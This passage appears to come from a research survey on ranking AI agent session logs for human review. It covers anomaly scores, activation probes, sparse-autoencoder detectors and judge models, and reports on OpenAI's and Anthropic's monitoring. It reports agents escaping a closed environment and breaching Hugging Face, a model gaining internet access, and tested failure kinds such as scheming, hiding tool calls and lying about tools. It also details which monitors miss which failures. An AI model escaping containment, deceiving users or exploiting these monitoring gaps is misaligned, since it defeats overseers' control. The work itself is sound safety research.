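| 10,000 | 5 days | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 50 days | 10 days |
| 100 | 500 days | 100 days |
| 8 | 17 years | 3.4 years |

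A small random audit would reveal a widespread scam that the detector classifies as normal, but it would almost never find a rare, serious incident.

Sampling more heavily from some parts of the ranking can shorten the wait to find a missed session. Suppose the team reads the top 150 sessions, 30 random ones from the next 10,000, and 20 random ones from everything below that. If the eight missed sessions all rank in the middle band, reviewers will find one about every 42 days instead of every 17 years. They read about one in 333 sessions in that band, so the team can still estimate totals correctly by counting each one found as about 333. If the eight are spread evenly over the whole log, sampling the middle band more heavily helps little.

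Each random review uses time that could have gone to a more suspicious session. If harmful sessions are spread evenly over the 200 most suspicious, replacing 20 of those reviews with random ones loses a tenth of the harmful sessions the list would have found. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests to check payments chosen only for being informative, because each such check leaves a riskier payment unchecked. A team would probably have to make random reviews a fixed part of the job, so that they don't compete with alerts on a busy day.

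Teams sometimes use complaints in place of a random sample. The company behind *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) receives emails that customers believe its filter has misjudged, but some customers report far more than others. Its staff instead estimate precision by labeling a random sample of the emails that the filter flagged. This gives a fair estimate of false alarms, but estimating how much the filter misses would require a random sample of the emails it let through.

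### When a likely harm isn't the best one to review

Even a perfect estimate of which sessions are harmful wouldn't settle what to read first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that a team should also consider what a review can achieve. They propose this score for answers from a language model:

review value = *r* × *c* × *h* / *q*

*r* is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, *c* is how fully a reviewer could correct it using the available evidence, *h* is the impact of the error, and *q* is the cost of the review.

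The formula could reverse a ranking by risk when applied to agent logs. Suppose session A has a 10% chance of being harmful and takes 40 minutes to read, but the agent has already deleted the files and a reviewer can do little to recover them, so *c* is 0.1. Session B has a 5% chance of being harmful and takes ten minutes to read, and the account is still active, so a reviewer could stop further damage and *c* is 0.8. If harm in either session would have the same impact, B has 16 times the review value of A. An anomaly score can't replace *r* directly, because it isn't a probability of harm. The team would first need labelled sessions to find out how often sessions in each score range are harmful.

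Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. A reviewer who can read 20% of the answers reads 144, so even a perfect ranking leaves 60% of the 360 wrong answers unread. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value did about equally well, leaving 60.5% and 60.0% of the wrong answers unread.

After review, 88.1% of wrong answers remained uncorrected when the ranking used risk, and 71.6% when it used review value. The risk ranking selected about 43 wrong answers that a reviewer could correct from the evidence, compared with about 102 for the review-value ranking.

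Much of this gain follows from how the researchers built the test. They set the values of *c* and *h* by hand for each type of error, with correctability at 1.00 for a wrong number and 0.09 for a claim that goes beyond its evidence. The second measure counts all the wrong numbers as correctable and none of the overbroad claims, so a ranking that favours wrong numbers is bound to do well on it. When Park and colleagues raised the two hand-set components of *c* by 0.2, review value lost its advantage and did slightly worse than risk, at 88.8% against 88.1%. They also gave every review the same cost, so the main test does not test the effect of *q*. No people reviewed the answers.

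Because it favoured correctable errors, ranking by review value also left more of the impact-weighted total of wrong answers unread, at 66.8% compared with 54.9% for ranking by risk. In one detailed run, every overbroad claim fell below the cutoff. This could be dangerous for AI logs, since a serious harm that nobody can reverse would get a low value of *c*. Reading such a session may still let the team close an account, warn victims or recognise the next attempt, but the second measure does not count these benefits.

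The paper shows that two rankings can find the same number of wrong answers but differ greatly in what reviewers can do about those answers. A team that adopts the formula would have to set its own values for impact and correctability, and should check how much changing those values alters the list.

### What reviewers miss

Nearly all of these results assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers overlooked 30% of the harmful sessions they read, they would find about 13 in a list that contained 18.

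Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The volunteers tended to stop looking too soon when tools were rare.

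Those percentages don't transfer to AI logs, because searching an image takes seconds, while a reviewer may spend ten minutes on a session and has to judge what the user intended. The effect could well go in the same direction, though, and it would matter most for random audits. In a good list of 200 sessions, 9% might be harmful, compared with 0.002% in a random sample of the assistant's traffic. Reviewers would then be least alert during random audits, which are supposed to reveal blind spots. A team can measure this by adding known harmful sessions to both kinds of list, without telling reviewers which they are, and counting how many they catch in each.

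False alarms may also wear reviewers down. Veeramachaneni and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators might ignore further alerts after too many false ones, but neither study measured this effect. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed security analysts for *99% False Positives*. The analysts confirmed that false alarms were very common and attributed most to behaviour that the tool had detected correctly but that had a legitimate explanation. Unusual behaviour in AI logs can also be harmless. Interviews can show what analysts find burdensome, but not how many real attacks they miss as a result.

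Attaching a reason to each flag might help reviewers. Tuor and colleagues' system can report, for example, that an employee sent an abnormal number of emails with attachments after midnight. They hoped this would make analysts faster and more accurate, though they didn't test it. But in experiments on other tasks, explaining an AI system's advice made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people classified product reviews and answered law-school admission questions.

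An anomaly detector flags a session as unusual, and the reviewer judges whether it is harmful. A convincing explanation of why the session was flagged could still lead the reviewer to treat an odd session as harmful, or to read only the passage it points to and miss something worse elsewhere. A team could test this by giving the same sessions to two groups of reviewers, showing the explanations to only one group, and comparing the groups' errors and reading times.

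## Experiments on language-model and agent logs

Most of the studies so far used records of ordinary computers, card payments or office workers. Fewer use sessions of AI agents or the numbers a language model computes internally as it runs. To score a detector, researchers must know which records are anomalous. Labelled incidents are scarce, so researchers usually create the anomalies themselves, and a detector can then score well by recognising how the anomalies were made.

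### TrajAD: faults added to good sessions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, started from a public collection of successful agent sessions. It covers 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and embodied AI, where an agent acts in a physical or simulated space. They made a faulty copy of each session in three steps:

1. A program picks a step, usually one in the middle, and changes it.
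2. A language model writes the rest of the session so that it follows from the changed step.
3. The program labels the session as anomalous and records the changed step as the place of the fault.

There are three kinds of fault: the agent fails because of bad reasoning or a wrong tool call, it succeeds but wastes steps on loops and detours, or it continues when the task is impossible or already finished. These faults aren't necessarily harmful, so the experiment tests how well a model finds faulty work.

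The method produced 31,742 faulty sessions, each paired with its original. People checked 500 sessions and agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a session and report whether it contains a fault and where. Despite its name, TrajAD is a classifier trained on labelled faults and doesn't compare sessions with a baseline.

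In early tests, models identified the step containing the error up to about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying what was wrong with it. The researchers therefore counted an answer as correct only if the step number matched exactly and the model's description of the error resembled the true one. The required similarity was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a loose standard for the wording.

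| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Fault correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini, untrained | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |

(Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty sessions. "Untrained" means that the model had instructions but no training on these faults.)

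Training helped a lot, especially with locating the fault. But all the untrained models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show that TrajAD would beat a large current model. On an evenly balanced test, its precision and recall imply that it flagged very roughly 17% of normal sessions. At that rate, TrajAD would raise about 170,000 false alarms a day for an assistant with 1,000,000 daily sessions.

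### Trajectory Guard: training on good sessions only

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, built a detector that is closer to an anomaly score because it trains only on good sessions, 5,752 of them. It has two parts. One network converts an embedding of the user's task into 128 numbers. The other reads the embeddings of the agent's steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers, and tries to rebuild the steps from those. Training minimizes

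loss = max(0, *d*(task, own session) − *d*(task, other session) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error

where *d* is distance. The first term pulls each task towards its own session and away from the sessions of other tasks. The second teaches the network which steps usually occur together and in what order. A session can therefore look wrong because it doesn't suit the task or because its steps don't fit together. With only the first term, F1 on validation data was 0.82, and with only the second it was 0.75. With both it was 0.92.

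The main test contained 1,000 unaltered sessions and 836 good sessions into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps. In one example, an agent dealing with roaming charges and phone upgrades also searches for new applications to download. The table's figures for the share of good sessions flagged are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Altered sessions found | Good sessions flagged | F1 | Time per session |
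|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5, as judge model | 98% | 6% | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | 5% | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini, as judge model | 97% | 10% | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2, as judge model | 94% | 23% | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Variational autoencoder | 57% | 8% | 0.69 | Not given |
| One-class SVM | 71% | 73% | 0.55 | Not given |
| Isolation forest | 70% | 78% | 0.53 | Under 1 ms |

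A variational autoencoder, like the network in MemStream, learns to rebuild normal records. A one-class SVM learns a boundary around normal records. Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.88 on sessions written as plain commands and 0.94 on sessions written as structured tool calls.

The isolation forest flagged a larger share of the good sessions than of the altered ones. A program that flagged every session would have had an F1 of about 0.63, higher than that of the isolation forest or the one-class SVM. Advani attributes these results to the features, because the detectors received only the average of each session's step embeddings. The result is evidence against averaging, but it doesn't show how an isolation forest would do if it scored each step separately.

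Trajectory Guard has a milder form of the same problem. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of 11 or more, because it compresses each session into 128 numbers, which are too few to reconstruct a long session accurately. Long valid sessions therefore look anomalous.

### Signs of how the anomalies were made

TrajAD could have learned to recognise the language model that wrote the faulty endings. Its good sessions come unchanged from the original collection, while in each faulty session a different model's writing begins at or just after the changed step. Detecting that change in style would be enough to identify a faulty session and roughly locate the fault. There is no evidence that TrajAD does this, but its scores can't rule it out.

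Liu and colleagues tested whether TrajAD had merely memorized the tasks by training a version without any embodied tasks and then testing it on those. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost equal to the 83.8% of a version trained on every kind of task, though it located fewer faults (38.3% against 52.5%). TrajAD evidently learned something that carries over to new tasks. But the same procedure made the faults in the new tasks, so TrajAD may have learned to recognize the habits of the language model that wrote the faults. A better control would be to have that model rewrite the endings of good sessions without adding a fault, and then count how many TrajAD flags.

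Trajectory Guard couldn't learn signs of alteration in training, since its training data contained no altered sessions. But the evaluation is still circular, because Advani chose the alarm threshold using sessions that GPT-5 had altered in the same way as the test sessions. The prompt also asked GPT-5 for steps that were inconsistent with the rest of the session, and the detector measures that inconsistency. Detecting a theft in which every step suits the task would be a harder test.

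Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity and tries to address it with two outside datasets. Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of 3,802 sessions from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither dataset contained normal sessions, so these results can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. The detector may have flagged the sessions because they were faulty, or because they came from systems it had never seen.

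### Reading the numbers inside a model

The logs described so far record a model's inputs and outputs. Activations are the numbers the model computes in between. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it revises in successive stages called layers. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers.

Ordinary logs don't contain activations, and customers who use a model through another company's service usually can't get them. Activations also take up a lot of space. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a session of 20,000 tokens fill about 160 MB. Keeping only the last token's activations reduces that to 8 KB, or 8 GB for a million sessions. Most of the experiments below use the last token because its activations can depend on everything before it.

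An activation probe is a classifier that someone trains on activations labelled, for instance, harmful or harmless. The simplest kind multiplies each activation *a*ⱼ by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score(*x*) = *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ *a*ⱼ(*x*)

Like any classifier, a probe needs labelled examples. The alternative is to fit an anomaly score to activations from trusted sessions.

### Whether an output has its normal cause

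*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposes a more ambitious use of a model's internals. Its example is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond should stay in place. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. Someone who saw only the predictions couldn't tell the two cases apart.

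The proposal is to find the normal reason for an output on trusted examples, then check whether it also explains the output in a new case. Let *f*(*x*) measure some property of the model's output, such as how safe the diamond appears. For a new input *x*\*, the method would ask how much of the difference

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

follows from the causes that normally make *f* vary. If those causes leave much of it unexplained, the case is a mechanistic anomaly.

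The Alignment Research Center distinguishes looking for unusual processing from looking for unusual inputs. A model may process a strange input in the usual way, or an ordinary one in a strange way. In principle, looking at the processing addresses both harmless logs that look unusual and harmful logs that look ordinary. A question in a rare language would not stand out if the model answered it by its usual process. An agent that writes "backup complete" without making a backup might stand out even though its log looks ordinary.

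The difficulty is defining what counts as an explanation. The proposal, by its own account, lacked an adequate definition, and the Alignment Research Center still describes its current work as theoretical research on formal explanations of neural networks. Experiments use a simpler substitute, treating unusual activations as a sign of an unusual cause and measuring them with the same scores that people use on other features.

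### Tests on "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, created models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt but follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. The faulty rule gives the right answer only some of the time. The researchers fitted a Mahalanobis distance to Alice's easy questions, using the outputs of probes at every layer as features. They then checked whether Bob's hard questions scored higher than Alice's hard ones.

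In the original version, a detector could succeed by detecting that the name wasn't Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names of each kind and tested the detector only on names absent from its training data. On all but one task, detection was then as hard as before or harder.

The researchers trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many detectors on each. Some applied Mahalanobis distance or LOF to activations. Others used attribution, which estimates how the answer would change if part of the model's computation were replaced, for instance by its average value. Of these methods, attribution comes closest to measuring what caused the answer. The table gives the mean AUC of the detectors that learned only from trusted examples.

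| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88* | 0.89 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52* |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53* |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42* |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

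An asterisk marks a model that had not properly learned the two ways of answering, so a low score there may mean only that there was little to detect. That can't explain Llama's results on populations and on positive or negative texts, where the model had learned the faulty rule and detection was still close to chance. The science questions were also a poor test, since over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false".

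LOF on Mistral's activations had an AUC of 0.84 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agree and 0.81 on questions where they differ. When the answers agree, the output can't be used to tell Alice from Bob, so the activations carry information that the answer doesn't. This supports the idea behind the method, but the information may be about which kind of name is in the prompt rather than the faulty reasoning itself.

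Attribution had no clear advantage over plain activations. With LOF, both had an average AUC of 0.85 on Mistral, while on Llama attribution averaged 0.73 and activations 0.76. Attribution sometimes did far better on a single task. It reached 0.96 on Mistral for whether one statement follows from another, where activations reached 0.51, but it fell to 0.43 on positive and negative texts. A team without labelled anomalies would have no way to know which detector to trust on its own logs. Combining several scores on activations would not help much either, because they mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The correlation between the AUCs of Mahalanobis distance and LOF was 0.97.

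Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test data did better. The best one measures distance partly along the direction in which the test records vary more than the trusted ones, and it averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. A team that ranks each day's log at midnight would also have unlabelled data to use. But anomalies were common in this test, and 20 harmful sessions in a million would hardly affect how the whole log varies.

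Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may serve as weak detectors and high-stakes uses probably need better ones. At an AUC of 0.85, about 150,000 of a million normal sessions would, on average, score as more anomalous than a real anomaly.

### Scores on sparse-autoencoder features

An activation rarely has a meaning of its own, because a model spreads each concept across many activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. In a typical case from *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), the autoencoder converts 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 100 are nonzero at once.

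Their simpler detector sorts about 206,000 safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often. It then measures how far a new record lies from the centre μ of its nearest cluster:

score(*x*) = Σ |*z*ⱼ(*x*) − μⱼ|, summed over the features it keeps

A second version learns which features to keep in each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as its score. Chen and colleagues tested both on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These are averages over the five larger models in the test:

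| Score | AUC | Unsafe records found at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe, trained on unsafe examples | 0.99 | 94% |
| Sparse features, learned selection | 0.91 | 62% |
| Gaussian mixture on activations | 0.90 | 61% |
| Sparse features, most frequent | 0.90 | 47% |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.89 | 48% |

The probe had a large advantage, although it was also tested on harms for which it had labels. Among the scores that didn't use labels, a Gaussian mixture on ordinary activations did almost as well on average as the best score using sparse features, so sparse features added little. Those four scores had nearly equal AUCs, but the share of unsafe records they found ranged from 47% to 62%.

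The simpler detector's AUC fell much further when Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were not in the training data: everyday sentence-completion exercises and ordinary requests for help. It dropped to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. On three of the six models, the detector ranked safe records above unsafe ones more often than the reverse.

The researchers fixed this by using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data to adjust the scores in each cluster. AUC rose to at least 0.96 on every model. Unsafe records had gathered in a few clusters and the new harmless ones in others, so much of the improvement may come from learning which clusters are dangerous. The adjusted detector had labels for the same kinds of harm it was tested on, so its high AUC doesn't show that it would catch kinds it had no labels for.

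Another design scores how activations change between layers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts each layer's output from the next one's, then uses a version of the Mahalanobis distance that ignores how features vary together to measure how unusual the difference is. It combines the layers' results into one score. The method monitors every layer because the signs of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model, appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3 but in the late layers of Gemma 2.

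### Failures missing from the training data

The fairest way to compare methods for detecting harms that nobody has labelled is to test them on failures that are new to every method. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained their own detectors on a restricted set of conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure that the set left out.

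Their guard model is a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They combined its score with either a Mahalanobis distance on its activations or perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds the text. They also tested a judge model that had no safety training and rated conversations from 0 to 100 against written principles. The table shows the share of failures found at a 1% false-alarm rate. All results use versions of Gemma 2 9B.

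| Kind of failure | Guard model | Guard and Mahalanobis | Guard, Mahalanobis and perplexity | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds in the training data | 91% | 91% | 91% | 50% |
| Jailbreaks | 46% | 65% | 70% | 33% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Hiding tool calls from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
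| Scheming | 37% | 48% | 51% | 11% |
| Extreme flattery | 50% | 54% | 60% | 20% |
| Trying to control the user | 83% | 88% | 90% | 14% |

On the seven kinds of failure that were not in the training data, the guard model found 31% of cases on average, and adding both anomaly scores raised this to 39%. The paper's headline averages are higher because they include the kinds in the training data. The gain came from failures that the guard model already partly recognised. On deceptive tool use and insecure code, which are closest to what an agent's log would contain, every method missed at least 85% of cases. Perplexity does poorly here because it is averaged over the whole conversation, so a few odd words in a tool call change it little.

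The judge model did best on hidden tool calls, where the misconduct is easy to describe but may not look unusual. Its other results were poor partly because it sometimes gave safe conversations a very low rating. Keeping false alarms at 1% then required a cutoff so low that hardly any unsafe conversations reached it. Five of the six models tested as judges found nothing at that cutoff. Newer and larger models might do much better.

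Feng and colleagues also measured the false alarms that come with catching new failures. They translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which the training data didn't contain. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the baseline cut the rate to 7.6%, with no loss of recall. A team can therefore correct this kind of mistake with a few examples once reviewers have noticed it, though 7.6% is still a high rate for any language that many customers use.

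### Unsupervised scores, trained detectors and judge models

Labels help detect known kinds of harm. The probe found 94% of unsafe records, compared with 62% for the best score that didn't use labels, and the guard model found 91% of familiar failures, compared with 50% for the judge. Judge models did better on altered agent sessions, where the best one scored slightly higher than Trajectory Guard. A judge model also outperformed a random cut forest on the suspicious logins in Henshaw and Karmakar's study. In both cases, the judge had a description of what to look for.

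Anomaly scores helped a trained detector with kinds of logs that nobody had labelled, but they were not a substitute for it. Feng and colleagues tested their scores only in combination with the guard model, so their results don't show what the scores would detect alone.

The methods differ most in how much computation they need. If a company records activations as its model runs, a probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per record, and a full Mahalanobis distance needs about 17 million. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so either score adds less than 1% to the computation for a single token, whereas a judge model has to process the whole session again.

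A company could run a judge on every session if speed were the only constraint. At Gemini's 603 ms per session, a million sessions take about 168 hours, so seven requests running at once would finish within a day. But Advani's sessions were short lists of steps, and a log of 20,000 tokens would take longer and cost much more. It would cost less to score every session with a cheap method first and run the judge only on the few thousand that score highest, but the judge would miss any harmful session with a low first score.

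No published test appears to compare an unsupervised score, a trained detector and a judge model on the same records at a small review budget. The nearest evidence is from Feng and colleagues, who varied the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 2%, adding the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model raised average recall from 44% to 56%. At 0.5%, it raised recall only from 34% to 35%. Reviewers who can read 200 of a million sessions need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%, which is 25 times lower still. The test had 2,160 harmless conversations of the familiar kind, so 0.02% of them would be less than half a conversation. Researchers would need about 50,000 harmless records to observe even ten false alarms at that rate.

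## What AI companies report from deployed systems

AI companies have records of real sessions, which most experiments lack, and staff who read some of them. Their published accounts provide only indirect evidence about anomaly ranking, because nearly every stage they describe searches for predefined harms. The accounts are more useful for understanding the rest of the process, such as how many records software scans, how few reach a person, and how long that takes.

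### One thousand alerts in five months

OpenAI uses a monitor to check what its coding agents do inside the company. In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate-severity alert and went to OpenAI's safety and security staff. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model follows a hidden plan.

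If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, the monitor sent people one session in every 20,000 to 90,000. They received about seven a day, few enough to read them all. Many came from OpenAI's own staff, who were trying to provoke misconduct, so there were fewer genuine cases.

The monitor checks sessions for misconduct and raises an alert when a score passes a cutoff. It doesn't measure how unusual a session is. A team that can read 200 sessions a day would still have time for about 193 after reading the ones that raised alerts, and a ranked list would let it read the next most suspicious sessions.

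OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor works is that it flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. Employees report only what they notice, so this doesn't show how many problems both they and the monitor missed. The simulation of AI² had the same weakness because it counted only attacks that somebody had already reported.

### Four layers of screening

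In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response. The early layers use little computation to narrow many sessions down to a few, which the later layers examine using more computation.

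| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Numbers the model computes as it runs |
| 1 | A judge model | The agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool calls |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's whole history, plus tests that the investigator runs itself |
| 3 | A further automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents |

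According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI's judge model checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. The probes are classifiers, so they too depend on known kinds of misconduct. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the extra false alarms that result.

OpenAI also sends the judge model a random 5% of the activity that the probes didn't flag, a selection that needs no description of harm. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI does this because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

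Suppose the assistant with 1,000,000 daily sessions used this design, and its probes flagged 20,000 sessions, including 12 of the 20 harmful ones. A random 5% of the other 980,000 adds 49,000 sessions. On average, this sample would include 0.4 of the eight harmful sessions that the probes missed, or one every two and a half days. People reading 100 randomly chosen sessions from the sample each day would take an average of 3.4 years to reach a harmful one.

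The accuracy of the team's estimate still depends on how much of the harm the judge model detects. If the probes miss 240 harmful sessions in 30 days, a one-in-20 sample will contain about 12 of them. If the judge model detects half of those, the team will have six confirmed cases. It would multiply six by 20 and estimate that the probes had missed 120 harmful sessions, half the true number.

An anomaly score could choose some of these extra sessions. If the company gave 9,000 of the 49,000 random places to the strangest unflagged sessions, it would still sample about 4% of the rest at random. If just one of the eight missed sessions ranked among those 9,000, the judge model would receive about 1.3 missed sessions a day instead of 0.4. A list of 9,000 is 45 times as long as the reviewers' list of 200, so a moderately good anomaly score is much more likely to be useful for the judge model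 than for the reviewers.

Some of OpenAI's traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the judge model. This includes internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and the training of its most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. For this traffic, the judge model checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

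#### From the judge model to a person

At the second layer, OpenAI divides the flagged cases by purpose. Security investigators look for events that need intervention, such as an agent getting into a system without permission, while alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. This split resembles AWS's advice to keep urgent cases out of the general queue.

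The third layer covers sensitive work, including training, evaluations and internal use of Codex. It compares the agent's transcript with outside evidence to determine whether to alert a person. A high-priority alert typically reaches the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

False alarms limit how far OpenAI can rely on this system. Diario TI reports that it can page someone at any hour only for alerts from the training of OpenAI's most advanced models. The system pages people only during working hours for most other traffic, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. The company is working on a rule that would pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

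Outside evaluators from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found gaps in the coverage of an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring system, CNA reported in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested the new system on agent behaviour recorded in July. The monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's view that responders would have had time to interrupt the agents before they reached outside services.

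The replay is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of incident. OpenAI expanded the monitors in response to this incident, so staff knew what had gone wrong. Diario TI points out that nobody independent has published a check of the result. It also reports that OpenAI publishes no detection rates. The company says only that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than those built on two related models. OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol, which explains part of the difference.

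A better anomaly score would not have fixed two of the problems behind OpenAI's July incident. The company had not switched on its misconduct monitors for the evaluations in which the incident began. A separate cybersecurity tool gave a warning on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

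A real incident in September is better evidence of how quickly monitoring works. During an OpenAI training run, a model gained internet access from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

A nightly list of unusual sessions would have been far too slow in September. In the July incident it might have arrived in time, because the first alert in the replay came more than 30 hours before the breach. But the sessions would have had to rank in the top 200, which is doubtful. The agents shared their work through an improvised message board, so many of their logs may have been similar, and near-identical sessions lower each other's anomaly scores in methods such as LOF.

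### Traffic from customers

OpenAI runs a different version of the system for customers who use tools with models above the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. This version doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. When it can intervene automatically, it pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI has promised some customers that it won't retain their data, which can leave the monitor with less context.

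Ranking these sessions for reviewers at the AI company is useless if no reviewer there reads them. The customer's security team could use a ranking, but its baseline would include only that customer's sessions. A firm with 5,000 sessions a day has far less history for comparison than the AI company does, though its sessions may be more alike.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described systems for customer traffic that run probes first and pass suspicious cases to a language model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares the two. Anthropic's probes use every layer of the model, take both the request and the reply as input, and are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes use one middle layer, take only the request as input, and are designed to detect help with cyberattacks. For every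 method that Google DeepMind tested, existing jailbreaks got past it more than 1% of the time.

Both systems target specific kinds of misuse, so neither would flag a new type of fraud, however unusual, unless it resembled requests about weapons or hacking.

### Anthropic's samples and searches

Anthropic's automated monitors read transcripts after the fact. In a comparison of three companies, Diario TI (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews some of its traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and that the incidents in Anthropic's hacking exercises occurred in that traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of the rest afterwards.

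The four incidents involved seven runs. If a program picks each run independently with a probability of *r*, the chance that it picks at least one of *m* harmful runs is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*

If *r* is 0.2% and there are seven harmful runs, the chance of picking at least one is 1.4%. At OpenAI's rate of 5%, it would be 30%. For a 95% chance of picking at least one, there would have to be about 1,500 harmful runs at the lower rate or 59 at the higher one. Sampling at 0.2% could reveal a widespread fault in an evaluation, but if there were only a handful of serious incidents, it would nearly always miss them all.

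#### The search that missed some transcripts

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own logs for similar incidents. It first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent for the search to save time. The scan led it to the three incidents it announced on 30 July.

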